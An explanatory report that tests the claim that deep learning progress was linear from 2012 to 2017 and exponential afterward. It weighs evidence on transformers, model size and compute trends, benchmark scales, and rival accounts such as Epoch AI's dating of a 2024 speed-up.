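# Was deep learning progress linear from 2012 to 2017 and exponential after 2017?

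## The claim, and what linear and exponential mean for AI progress

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) that trains neural networks, which are programs built from many layers of simple adjustable units, on large collections of examples. It became the leading approach to AI after 2012. According to a common account, progress was roughly linear from 2012 to 2017 and became exponential after 2017, when researchers at Google published a network design called the transformer. In this report, "the 2017 claim" refers to that account.

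Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, co-founders of the Center for Humane Technology, gave a popular version of the claim in *The AI Dilemma* (2023), a talk that the centre released as a podcast. Raskin dates the change to 2017, with a new "engine" that lay mostly unused for about three years before picking up speed in 2020. Harris attributes the change to researchers adopting a shared approach. Those in vision, speech and robotics used to work separately, with different methods, and might get "two percent, three percent improvements" in their own areas. Once they all built on the same kind of model, he says, "everyone's contributing to one curve", which he calls exponential. He calls the earlier gains "incremental", which is vaguer than "linear", and the three-year delay leaves some doubt about whether the change came in 2017 or 2020.

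### From AlexNet to large language models

The starting date comes from the ImageNet contest, a yearly competition in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won it by a wide margin with a neural network that soon became known as AlexNet. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that the network had 60 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The researchers trained it on two graphics processing units, or GPUs, which were designed to draw images for video games. Both drawing images and training a neural network require many simple calculations at the same time. After AlexNet, most of the field moved to deep networks and GPUs.

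Language was harder to fit to this hardware. Before 2017 the best systems for translation and similar tasks were mostly recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time because each step needs the result of the previous one. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, which dropped recurrence and kept attention, a mechanism that earlier systems had used alongside it. A transformer compares each word with the others in the text, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and combines information from those words in proportion to the weights. These calculations mainly involve multiplying large tables of numbers, which a GPU can do for every position in a training sentence at the same time.

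In the first results, the larger transformer scored 28.4 on a standard English-to-German test using BLEU, a measure from 0 to 100 of how closely a machine translation overlaps with human ones. The best earlier system, a combination of several models, had scored 26.36. This modest gain of two points looks much like the increments that Harris assigns to the years before 2017. The drop in computation was more striking. The transformer needed less than a third as much as the earlier system, and it trained in three and a half days on eight GPUs.

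The 2017 claim therefore depends mostly on what people built with the design afterwards. Nearly all large language models are transformers trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a vast body of text. Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025) estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-2, released in 2019, on about 4 billion tokens and GPT-4, released in 2023, on almost 13 trillion. GPT-3, which came between them, had 175 billion parameters, nearly three thousand times as many as AlexNet.

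### Inputs, scores and capability

Figures like these describe the inputs to the models. Whether they also describe progress depends on what "progress" means, because at least three things have grown since 2012: inputs, measured performance and capability.

Inputs are the resources that developers use, mainly money, data and training compute. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication. According to Our World in Data, a high-end graphics card running at full capacity for a year performs about 1.1 million petaFLOP, where a petaFLOP is a thousand trillion operations. The largest training run in its data as of January 2025 used 50 billion petaFLOP, which would take that card roughly 45,000 years. Inputs are easy to reason about because they are counts, so doubling training compute simply means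 doubling the number of operations.

Measured performance is a model's score on some test. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models from different years and makers. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the top models score close to the highest level any model has reached and the differences between them are too small to distinguish from statistical noise. They measured this by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the gap's expected error. Nearly half of the 60 language benchmarks they examined were saturated, and older benchmarks were saturated more often. Top models can also cluster at a low score, and the researchers call this stagnation. A flat stretch in a chart of benchmark scores may therefore mean that models have stopped improving,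 or only that the test can no longer measure their improvement.

Language models can also be measured without exam questions. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, so lower is better. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. If a model's perplexity halves from 40 to 20 and again to 10, its loss falls by about 0.69 each time, from 3.69 to 3.00 to 2.30.

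By AI progress, most people mean growth in capability, or how much a system can do. Capability has no agreed unit. Researchers infer it from scores, and it is an open question whether any score is an interval scale, on which equal differences in score always represent equal differences in capability.

One of these can grow exponentially while another grows linearly. Suppose developers use ten times as much compute every year, and each tenfold increase adds five points to a benchmark score. Compute then grows exponentially but the score rises linearly, so exponential growth in compute does not prove that progress is exponential.

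### Linear growth, exponential growth and the logarithmic axis

A quantity grows linearly when it gains the same amount every year, as in 10, 20, 30, 40. The formula is y = a + bt, where a is the starting value, b is the yearly gain and t is the time in years. A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by the same factor every year, as in 10, 20, 40, 80. The formula is y = a × 2^(t/T), where T is the doubling time.

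Harris's "two percent, three percent" could describe either linear or exponential growth. If accuracy on some task rises by three percentage points a year, from 60% to 63% to 66%, the growth is linear. If a quantity grows by three percent of its current value each year, the growth is exponential, and the quantity doubles about every 23 years. The speed of growth therefore doesn't determine whether it is linear or exponential.

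Charts of exponential growth often use a logarithmic axis, on which equal distances stand for equal multiplications instead of equal additions. The values 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are therefore evenly spaced, and exponential growth becomes a straight line. CORE Econ's economics textbook chapter *Uneven development on a global scale* uses such an axis for income per person and explains that a straight line means a constant growth rate and a steeper line means a faster one. Linear growth on the same axis is a curve that flattens out, because going from 10 to 20 is a doubling, while going from 30 to 40 is a gain of only a third.

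If the 2017 claim is right, progress plotted on an ordinary axis should follow a straight line up to 2017 and curve upward afterward. On a logarithmic axis, it should follow a flattening curve up to 2017 and a straight line afterward. Two straight lines that meet at an angle in 2017 on a logarithmic axis would instead mean that progress was exponential both before and after 2017, but with a different doubling time.

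Many readers find logarithmic axes hard. Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020), in *The public doesn't understand logarithmic graphs often used to portray COVID-19*, showed 2,000 US residents the same count of deaths, using a linear axis for half the participants and a logarithmic axis for the other half. When asked which of two weeks had more deaths, 84% of the linear group answered correctly, compared with 41% of the logarithmic group, though both groups were about equally confident. The questions were about changes over a week or so, which are easy to see on a linear axis, and the logarithmic group might have done better on questions about growth rates. The result is still a reason for care with AI charts, since many use a logarithmic axis.

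In ordinary speech, "exponential" often just means "very fast". Merriam-Webster's *Can 'Exponential' Mean 'Lots'?* defends including this sense in the dictionary, "characterized by or being an extremely rapid increase", because people do use the word that way, to the annoyance of mathematicians. If the 2017 claim uses the loose sense, its second half means only that progress after 2017 was rapid. Few people would dispute that, and no doubling time could confirm or refute it. In the strict sense, the claim is a real hypothesis, and sources disagree with it in opposite ways. *When will we spend enough to train transformative AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes growth in the power of deep learning systems as exponential all the way from AlexNet. A 2026 conference paper, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, denies that the data since 2019 support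 exponential growth.

Acceleration alone does not show that growth is exponential. *Exponential Functions and Scientific Progress* (2023), a short essay, grants that breakthroughs come in surges and that science is in this sense non-linear, but argues that non-linear growth need not be exponential. The sequence 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 speeds up, since each addition is larger than the last, but the multiplying factor shrinks from 4 to about 1.6, whereas exponential growth would keep it constant. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, the research group Epoch AI looked for a speed-up in capability data by trying several curves, including a straight line, a line with one breakpoint (a date at which the slope changes), a quadratic curve, a power law and an exponential. Several of these can fit a few years of noisy results about equally well.

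Linear and exponential growth are also hard to distinguish over short periods. As Lienhard, an engineer at the University of Houston, points out, all exponential growth looks linear at first. A quantity that starts at 100 and grows by 5% a year reaches 127.6 after five years. If it grew by 5 a year instead, it would reach 125. Few AI measurements are precise enough to detect that difference, and the supposedly linear period from 2012 to 2017 is five years long. But this is a problem only when growth is slow, because something that doubles every six months grows about a thousandfold in five years.

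### One set of results, three shapes

Whether progress looks linear or exponential can depend heavily on which number we use to measure it. For example, a hypothetical image classifier takes the same test every year for five years, and each year it makes half as many mistakes as the year before.

| Year | Error rate | Accuracy | Logarithm of the error rate (base 2) | Images per mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
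| 1 | 16% | 84% | 4 | about 6 |
| 2 | 8% | 92% | 3 | about 12 |
| 3 | 4% | 96% | 2 | 25 |
| 4 | 2% | 98% | 1 | 50 |
| 5 | 1% | 99% | 0 | 100 |

Accuracy rises by 8 points, then by 4, 2 and 1, so a chart of it shows progress slowing. Gains in accuracy eventually have to shrink because accuracy cannot pass 100%. The logarithm of the error rate drops by exactly one each year, which is linear progress. The number of images classified per mistake doubles each year, which is exponential progress. All three columns come from the same five tests, and each is reasonable to report. Someone who checks the classifier's output by hand would care most about images per mistake, because it determines how often they have to make a correction. Someone who wants to know what share of a photo collection will be labeled correctly would look at accuracy.

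The example also shows why progress is hard to measure once a classifier makes few mistakes on a benchmark. If the test has 1,000 images, the first halving cuts the mistakes from 160 to 80, a difference far too large to be chance. The last halving cuts them from 20 to 10. If the two results are independent, that difference is about 1.8 times its standard error, and researchers usually require about two before they call a difference real. The test is therefore large enough to establish only the first improvement, even though the two are the same size on the logarithmic measure.

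Switching measures partway through can make these numbers appear to support the 2017 claim. The logarithm of the error rate falls linearly from year 1 to year 3 (4, 3, 2), and the number of images per mistake grows exponentially from year 3 to year 5 (25, 50, 100). Someone who combined the two would conclude that progress turned from linear to exponential in year 3, although the classifier improved in the same way every year. The same mistake is a real risk for the years around 2017, because the usual evidence for the earlier period is accuracy on image benchmarks, while the usual evidence for the later one is the compute, data and parameters of language models. A fair test of the claim has to follow one quantity, on one scale, across both periods.

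## The case that progress changed pace in 2017

The most popular argument for a change of pace in 2017 is that the transformer brought separate fields of AI research together. Harris and Raskin describe machine learning before 2017 as a group of disciplines with different textbooks and even different buildings, whose researchers could not really read each other's papers. Raskin says the transformer let researchers "treat absolutely everything as language". A sentence breaks into words, a picture into small patches and a recording into short sounds, and the same network can learn to predict the missing or next piece of any of them. An improvement in one field then "became an advance in every part of the AI world".

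### What Harris and Raskin call exponential

The speakers use the word "exponential" throughout the talk to describe research in general, voice cloning and the fraud it makes possible, and the effect of AI on other arms races. They give a few figures, but they don't name a quantity that doubles or give a doubling time.

Some of these concern theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else is thinking. According to Raskin, OpenAI's GPT models had none in 2018 and barely any in 2019. They reached the level of a four-year-old in 2020, a seven-year-old in January 2022 and almost a nine-year-old in November 2022. He stresses that the last two years of development took less than one calendar year. But the previous three took between one and two calendar years, depending on when in 2020 the models reached the four-year-old level. That is 1.5 to 3 years of development per calendar year,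 compared with about 2.4 for the last step. From 2020 onward, a straight line fits the figures as well as a curve does.

Raskin also shows a chart of how long AI took to reach human level on various tests. It took about 20 years on the oldest ones, but by 2020 it was passing new tests almost as fast as researchers could write them. This suggests faster progress, but how long a test lasts also depends on how hard it is. If models can nearly pass a test when it is released, they will soon pass it even if progress isn't speeding up. His other example is a group of forecasters who predicted in 2021 that AI would reach 52% accuracy on competition mathematics in four years. It passed 50% in less than one. The forecasters were too cautious, but a fast linear rise would also have beaten their forecast.

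People closer to the research describe a similar change but date it later than 2017. In the Twitter thread *The ongoing consolidation in AI is incredible*, Andrej Karpathy (2021) recalled that vision, speech and language were completely separate when he started about a decade earlier. He said their networks had begun to look identical only over the "approx. last two years", which puts the merger at around 2019 or 2020. Raskin's account is close to Karpathy's, and both mention that a transformer takes about 200 lines of code. But Karpathy's point is that ideas now spread quickly between fields, which is a weaker claim than exponential growth.

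Sutskever, one of the three researchers behind AlexNet, puts the turning point in 2020. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that 2012 to 2020 was an "age of research" and 2020 to 2025 an "age of scaling", give or take some years. He attributes the change to GPT-3 and the discovery of scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's loss to its size, data and compute. The 2017 claim is therefore strongest as a claim that something in 2017 caused progress to change pace one to three years later.

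### How the transformer could have changed the pace

The first part of the proposed mechanism is a common architecture. Karpathy points out that a transformer can take in words, patches of an image, pieces of speech, or the sequence of situations, actions and rewards that a game-playing program learns from. The network itself needs only minor changes. Before transformers, a better way to train a speech recognizer usually helped only speech recognition.

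The transformer also suits GPUs, which matters more as models grow. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) compares such designs to a method with high overhead that is faster only on large problems. For example, if one method takes 1,000 × N steps to solve a problem of size N and another takes N × N, the first is slower at size 100 (100,000 steps against 10,000) but faster at size 10,000 (10 million against 100 million). Someone with only enough compute for small problems would have no reason to switch to the first method.

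This could explain why the effect came late. Sutskever told Patel that no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64 GPUs. Patel suggested that the design became standard only after researchers had confirmed its value with more and more compute, and Sutskever agreed.

Bigger models need more data. AlexNet learned from about 1.28 million images, each labeled by a person. A model that learns to predict the next word needs no labels, since the text already contains the answer, so developers can use as much text as they can collect. But this way of learning is older than the transformer. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) covers language models going back to a recurrent network from 2012. The transformer may have made it possible to learn from very large amounts of text with less computation.

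Harris and Raskin emphasize pooled effort most, but Sutskever sees a drawback in it. He told Patel that scaling "sucked out all the air in the room" because everyone started doing the same thing, until there were more companies than ideas. A shared design lets more researchers use a good idea, but it may also leave them with fewer different ideas to share. Nobody in these discussions has measured which effect is larger.

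The last part of the case is that scaling is easier to fund than research. Sutskever says companies love scaling because it is "a very low-risk way of investing your resources". A manager who pays for more data and compute, using a recipe that has already worked, can expect a better model, while research may turn up nothing. If the results are good enough to justify an even larger budget next time, spending can keep multiplying. Spending could therefore be a source of exponential growth after 2017, though in inputs and not necessarily in capability.

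### The jump in model size

The clearest numerical support for a change of pace comes from model parameter counts. Epoch AI's *Parameter Counts in Machine Learning* covers 139 systems from 1952 to 2021, chosen for their citations, awards or historical importance. From 2000 until some time between 2016 and 2018, parameter counts doubled every 18 to 24 months in every field studied. After that, language models began to grow much faster. The researchers put the new doubling time at 3 to 5 months in one passage, where they judged the slope by eye, and at 4 to 8 months in two others.

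A later paper from the same group, *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022), helps to explain the difference. It fitted trend lines to an expanded collection of 238 models and dated the change to mid-2018.

| Source | Period | Models | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2000 to 2016–2018 | All fields | 18–24 months |
| Epoch AI | From 2016–2018 | Language | 3–5 or 4–8 months |
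| Villalobos and colleagues | 1952 to 2018 | All fields | 39 months |
| Villalobos and colleagues | 2018 to 2022 | All fields | 4.2 months |
| Villalobos and colleagues | 2018 to 2022 | All fields, without the largest models | 8 months |

The estimated growth rate of model size after 2018 depends on how one treats the largest models. GPT-3 was ten times larger than any language model before it, and a group of models with more than 70 billion parameters followed, but very few models had between 20 and 70 billion. A single line fitted to all the models gives a doubling time of 4.2 months, while a line fitted only to those below the gap gives 8 months. Villalobos and colleagues found no trend above the gap. This looks more like steady doubling about every 8 months, with one large jump in 2020, than like sustained doubling every four months. The researchers also lean toward two separate trends,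 though they warn that dividing so few models into groups risks finding patterns in noise.

The estimates for the earlier period differ because the 39-month figure is an average over 66 years, which makes it a poor guide to the years from 2012 to 2017. Epoch AI's figure of 18 to 24 months for the period since 2000 is a fairer comparison.

Even the cautious figures imply a big change. Over five years, models grow about 6 to 10 times larger with a doubling time of 18 to 24 months, about 180 times larger with 8 months, and about 20,000 times larger with 4.2 months. For language models, no plausible correction for the choice of models seems likely to remove a difference that large.

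But these numbers support only part of the 2017 claim. Model size was already doubling every 18 to 24 months before 2017, which is exponential growth, not linear. The growth rate then increased, but much less outside language. Villalobos and colleagues describe the growth of vision models as more constant over the whole period, with only a moderate pace after 2018.

Parameter count is also an imperfect measure of what developers put into a model. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so it can be very large without needing proportionally more compute. Some early mixture-of-experts models are among the largest in the collection.

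Epoch AI calls its evidence for the break "weak support" and does not settle on a cause. The transformer may have made larger models worthwhile, or people may have noticed that larger models worked better. Competition could also have contributed. Villalobos and colleagues suggest that researchers who wanted to beat GPT-3 mostly tried even larger models.

### Whether the source of gains moved from algorithms to compute

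Another argument for a turning point is that most gains before 2018 came from better algorithms (network designs and training methods), while most gains afterward came from more compute. Developers can buy compute without waiting for the new ideas that better algorithms require, so this change, if it happened, would help explain why growth became faster and more regular.

Dividing the credit between algorithms and compute is complicated because the two interact. A better algorithm may add ten points to a small model's score but only five to a large one's, so its share depends on whether we count it before or after the increase in size. Erdil and Besiroglu, like Ho and colleagues, used Shapley values, which average a factor's contribution over every possible order of adding the factors.

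The results in vision fit the argument well. Erdil and Besiroglu credited algorithms with 70.6% of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNeXt-101, an image classifier from 2016. Over the longer span from AlexNet to BiT-L, which Google researchers published in 2019, they credited algorithms with 40.8%, compute with 47.2% and data with 12.1%. This suggests that the later gains relied much more on scaling. But BiT-L is a convolutional network like AlexNet, so vision researchers had turned to scale without needing the transformer.

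Language modelling fits this pattern less well, because larger models and more data already accounted for most of its progress before 2017. Ho and colleagues credited algorithms with about 41% of the improvement between a recurrent network from 2012 and one from 2016. That share fell to about 21% for the step from 2016 to an early transformer in 2018, and to between 5% and 13% for the steps from that transformer to later models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3.

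These percentages also depend on the formula behind them. Ho and colleagues assumed that algorithms improve at a constant exponential rate, so their formula would spread a sudden gain from the transformer over many years. To test for a change of pace, they let the rate change once, at the start of a chosen year. When they chose 2017, algorithms improved much faster afterward, while the other years from 2016 to 2020 gave only small differences. This is some of the best evidence for 2017. But the researchers found no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, since only one year gave a large effect and they had little data from before 2017.

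A defender of the 2017 claim could also object to counting algorithms and compute separately, because if the transformer made it worthwhile to train much larger models, it deserves part of the credit for scaling. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate may miss this contribution. The objection is a good one, but it concerns the cause of progress rather than its pace. Progress can come more from compute and less from algorithms without speeding up, and the share from algorithms may fall only because compute has grown more quickly.

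### Whether merging the fields makes growth exponential

The central step in Harris and Raskin's argument is that growth became exponential because the fields merged. But merging doesn't by itself make growth exponential. Suppose researchers in each of five fields find one improvement a year, which adds three points to their own field's score. After the fields merge, every field can use all five improvements, so each field's score rises by 15 points a year instead of three, which is faster but still linear.

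If each improvement instead raises performance by three percent of its current level, performance in each field doubles about every 23 years before the merger. After the merger, five improvements multiply together to raise performance by about 16 percent a year (1.03^5 ≈ 1.16), so it doubles about every 4.7 years. Growth is much faster but was already exponential, so in this case too the merger changes the rate of growth and not its shape.

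Linear growth adds a constant k each year, while exponential growth adds r × y, where r is a fixed rate and y is the level already reached. Sharing ideas among five fields can multiply k or r by five, but it can't turn k into r × y. Raskin's phrase "multiplicative across the entire set of fields" describes how many fields benefit from each advance. That number is limited, so the benefit can't keep multiplying year after year. Progress might also speed up while each field adopts the ideas that the others had already accumulated, then return to a steadier pace.

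Progress becomes exponential only if it speeds up further progress. Raskin mentions an influx of people into the field, and larger budgets could work the same way. If models attract researchers and money in proportion to how good they are, yearly gains grow as the models improve. This is plausible, but AlexNet's success also drew people and GPUs into deep learning, so the same feedback should have been at work from 2012. That is a problem for the claim that growth was linear until 2017.

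Harris and Raskin describe a more direct kind of feedback, in which AI improves AI, and say it leads to a "double exponential". Their examples were new when they gave the talk in early 2023. Researchers had used a language model to write training data for itself, and OpenAI had released Whisper, a program that can turn speech into more text for training. Another model had edited computer programs and made a quarter of them 2.5 times faster. If all the programs took equally long to run, those edits would cut the total running time by 15%. The gains would compound only if the model could keep finding similar improvements, and Raskin says nobody had yet fully applied the method to the model's own code. This feedback was only starting in 2023, so it can't have made growth exponential in 2017 or 2020.

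The transformer itself better explains how a single invention could lead to continued exponential growth. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) compared transformers with LSTMs, the leading recurrent networks before 2017, and found that the transformer's advantage increased with compute. If compute multiplies every year, the advantage over the LSTM can also multiply every year, even if nobody invents anything else. The researchers trained only small models, with at most 29 million parameters, and extrapolated to larger ones.

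They also showed that the result depends on which model is used as the baseline. They considered a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers. In this example, the exponential growth comes entirely from the increase in compute, so it would stop if developers stopped making their training runs larger.

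## Four rival accounts of the same years

People who doubt that progress went from linear to exponential in 2017 don't agree on an alternative. Some think growth was already exponential years before the transformer. Others think progress has been linear all along, and still others think the pace changed in 2024. A fourth group thinks nobody can settle the question without a better way to measure capability.

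### Exponential growth since about 2010

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) puts the turning point around 2010. It estimates the training compute of 123 milestone systems published since 1952. It treats compute as a measurable stand-in for progress because earlier research had linked compute to capability.

Before 2010, training compute grew roughly in line with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Afterward it doubled about every six months. The researchers can't date the change exactly, but starting the new trend in 2012 instead of 2010 makes almost no difference to their results.

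Sevilla and colleagues found that in late 2015, companies began to train a few models with 10 to 100 times as much compute as the usual trend would suggest, starting with AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. AlphaGo came about a year and a half before the transformer, and the researchers think big companies' large budgets explain the jump. Compute for ordinary models kept doubling at the same rate. The researchers are not confident that the largest models form a separate group.

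If this account is right, growth was already exponential from 2012 to 2017, and the transformer continued a trend that was several years old. Training compute plotted on a logarithmic axis should then follow a straight line from about 2010 through 2017 and beyond. A steeper line after 2017 would count against the account, as would a line that flattened before 2017, which would suggest linear growth.

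Language models are the hardest case for this account because their parameter counts began to grow so quickly. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* also reports that compute for notable language models grew about 9.5-fold a year after June 2017, compared with about fourfold a year for notable models of all kinds since 2010.

Epoch AI suggests that language models were catching up with the largest systems in other fields. For example, if the largest language models start with a hundredth of the compute those systems use, and their compute grows tenfold a year while compute in the other fields grows fourfold, they catch up in about five years. Until then, developers can train at a scale that others have already reached, but going further takes larger computing clusters than anyone has built. Growth should therefore slow once language models catch up, whereas it would stay fast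 if the transformer had caused a lasting change. Epoch AI found a slowdown around the middle of 2020, which favors the catch-up explanation, though its data are also consistent with compute for language models continuing to grow somewhat faster than in AI as a whole.

Even so, someone could accept all of these estimates and still think that capability rose linearly from 2012 onward.

### Linear progress throughout

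Vladimir Nesov, a commentator on AI progress, argues that capability rises at a steady pace because it grows with the logarithm of resources, and resources grow exponentially. He offers this as a rough description rather than a measurement, and thinks the claim of exponential progress is equally rough.

Nesov expects progress to continue even though logarithmic returns diminish strongly. Each improvement takes more resources than the last, but improvements keep coming at the same pace as long as resources keep multiplying at the same rate. Once AI companies can no longer increase their spending so quickly, falling hardware prices will still make more compute available each year. Nesov expects progress to become about three times slower between 2029 and 2032, so an improvement that recently took two and a half years would then take about eight.

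Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* gives a gloomier view of the same relationship. In a chart it discusses, a model's accuracy on a difficult high school mathematics contest rises in a straight line as compute increases. The compute axis is logarithmic, so each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying compute by the same factor. Computer scientists usually take such steep requirements as a sign that a problem is intractable, at least with the method in use. Nesov would accept that the requirements are steep, but they don't slow progress while developers can still afford the compute.

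Nesov doesn't accept exponential growth in AI revenue or investment as evidence that capability is growing exponentially. He says exponential growth in economic value is normal for a new technology. Sales can double every year because more people are buying a product, even if the product improves only steadily.

Nesov is mainly concerned with recent and future models. Applying his argument to the whole period since 2012 requires assuming that earlier neural networks also had logarithmic returns and that their resources grew at a steady exponential rate. The second assumption is close to what Sevilla and colleagues found. The two accounts can both be true, since Sevilla and colleagues describe inputs while Nesov describes outputs. Nesov's argument depends on exponential growth in inputs, because with logarithmic returns, progress would have slowed every year if compute had grown only linearly.

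If Nesov is right about the whole period, benchmark scores should follow roughly straight lines on an ordinary axis, except near the bottom and top of each test. Even if the transformer led developers to increase compute faster, scores would follow a steeper straight line, not an exponential curve. Scores that accelerated while resources grew at a constant rate would be evidence against his account.

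The evidence that fits Nesov's account least well is the time horizon, a measure from METR, an organization that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Nesov accepts that time horizons appear to grow at least exponentially, but he thinks most other benchmarks and people's general impressions fit linear progress better. How much this exception matters depends on whether time horizons or ordinary benchmark scores are closer to what we mean by capability.

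### A change of pace in 2024

Epoch AI dates the most recent change in the pace of progress to April 2024. Its evidence is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model. The best score rose almost twice as fast after that date as before it.

Epoch AI links the change to reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Much of their training uses reinforcement learning, in which a model receives rewards for good attempts. The dates match only roughly, since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, five months after the estimated break. Epoch AI also notes that several changes overlapped, with developers using more reinforcement learning and models using more compute per answer. It would be hard to say which of these mattered most.

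If reasoning models caused the acceleration, it should appear on several measures that don't share the same tests, and reasoning models should improve faster than non-reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the ECI frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. Evidence that progress had been speeding up gradually for years would count against a turning point in 2024, as would a lack of acceleration on other measures. One of the four measures Epoch AI examined, which is based on programming tasks, shows no acceleration.

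This account doesn't rule out a change in 2017, because the ECI analysis starts in December 2021 and doesn't cover the years before the transformer. But it does suggest a different kind of change, from linear progress to faster linear progress, since Epoch AI describes the ECI as rising linearly both before and after the break.

The 2024 account is harder to reconcile with Nesov's. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If capability depended only on the logarithm of training compute, that steady growth should have produced no acceleration in 2024. Nesov could reply that compute used for answering questions also counts as a resource, and that reinforcement learning made better use of both kinds of compute. This may be true, but the more resources we add after seeing the scores, the harder it is to test whether returns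 are logarithmic.

### No answer without a better scale

All the accounts so far assume that we can compare the sizes of improvements. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that we usually can't. Calling progress linear requires an interval scale, on which equal steps mean equal gains in capability. Calling it exponential also requires a true zero, because doubling has no meaning without one. For example, two degrees Celsius isn't twice as hot as one degree, because 0°C is only the freezing point of water.

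Lewis points out that the ECI and time horizons seem to show very different progress for the same models, with the ECI rising in a fairly straight line and time horizons curving steeply upward. He argues that the two graphs are essentially the same with a different vertical axis, because the logarithm of the time horizon rises almost in step with the share of METR's tasks that models complete. The shape of the hypothetical image classifier's progress also depended on the choice of measure.

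*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* makes a similar argument but is more favorable to measures with natural units. A typical benchmark score depends on which tasks its designers happened to include, whereas a time horizon estimates the real-world working time of a skilled person. Lewis thinks a natural unit isn't enough. Running speed also has one, and faster footballers are usually better, but a player who runs 10% faster isn't 10% better at football.

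On this account, good tests should mostly rank models in the same order but show different shapes of progress. The account would be less plausible if several unrelated tests agreed on how large the improvements were, especially if those sizes also predicted something outside the tests. Lewis compares AI measurement to early thermometers. Mercury and alcohol expand in slightly different ways, so thermometers using them gave different sizes for some temperature differences. Better instruments and theory eventually produced a scale that scientists could agree on. Lewis thinks something similar could happen for AI but expects it to be harder, partly because AI has few fixed reference points like the freezing and boiling of water.

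Lewis's argument doesn't affect counts such as training compute. He also thinks people can sometimes compare large gaps without an exact scale. For example, most people would agree that the gap in democracy between the United States and North Korea is larger than the gap between Iceland and the United States. A very large change after 2017 might therefore be recognizable, even if nobody could show that capability had begun to double at regular intervals.

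### What the accounts disagree about

Without a good scale, the shape of progress is harder to determine than the date when its pace changed. Suppose a score rises through 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 and 10, so the yearly gain doubles from one point to two after the fourth year. If we square every score, the yearly gains become 3, 5, 7, 20, 28 and 36. The straight sections become curves, but the sudden change still comes after the fourth year. The same is true of any smooth change of scale. A sharp change of pace in 2017 should therefore appear in 2017 on many measures, though noisy data could hide it.

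A scale can also make progress appear to change pace if it stretches some levels of capability more than others. Lewis suspects that this happened in 2024. Researchers introduced many new tests of mathematics, coding and reasoning around the time that reasoning models appeared. If these tests were better at separating models of similar ability, or favored what reasoning models do well, scores could accelerate without any acceleration in general capability. Time horizons may have a similar problem, because METR's longer tasks seem to separate models more sharply than its shortest ones. Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive, since the same pattern could appear if capability really accelerated.

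The 2017 claim and its four rivals therefore disagree on five main points.

| Point in dispute | Competing answers |
|---|---|
| Did inputs start to grow faster in 2017? | The 2017 claim needs a change around then if scaling explains the new pace. Sevilla and colleagues place the main change around 2010. |
| Did measured performance change pace in 2017? | Harris and Raskin think it became exponential. Nesov's argument implies no change unless resources began to grow at a different rate. |
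| Do exponential inputs produce exponential outputs? | The 2017 claim needs them to if scaling is the cause. Nesov and Forethought think returns are logarithmic, which would make outputs linear. |
| When did any later change of pace happen? | Epoch AI estimates April 2024. Lewis thinks the tests themselves may have produced that change. |
| Can any existing scale settle the shape of progress? | *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* gives more credit to measures with natural units. Lewis thinks that even these don't measure capability on an interval scale. |

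## Whether training compute grew faster after 2017

Training compute is the easiest of these quantities to check because it is a simple count, but developers often don't publish it, so outsiders have to estimate it. If the 2017 claim holds for compute, the amount used in the largest training runs should have grown linearly until 2017 and exponentially afterward.

### How researchers estimate training compute

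The most direct way to estimate training compute is to count the operations. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) does this for AlexNet. To process one image, AlexNet performs about 0.75 billion multiplications, each paired with an addition, which makes 1.5 billion operations. Training then works backward through the network to find out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about 3 billion more. AlexNet went through 1.2 million images 90 times, so at 4.5 billion operations per image, its training took just under 5 × 10^17 operations (FLOP).

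Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the group's database of AI models, estimates the training compute of transformer language models as six operations per parameter for each token. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens would therefore take about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP.

Researchers who know the hardware used can instead multiply the number of chips by each chip's top speed, the training time and the utilization, which is the fraction of top speed that the chips reach in practice. Utilization in large training runs is typically 30 to 50%, because chips lose time to memory and network delays. AlexNet trained for five to six days on two GPUs, each capable of 1.58 trillion operations a second. OpenAI assumed 33% utilization, and this method also gave just under 5 × 10^17 FLOP. Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can, because developers often don't report utilization.

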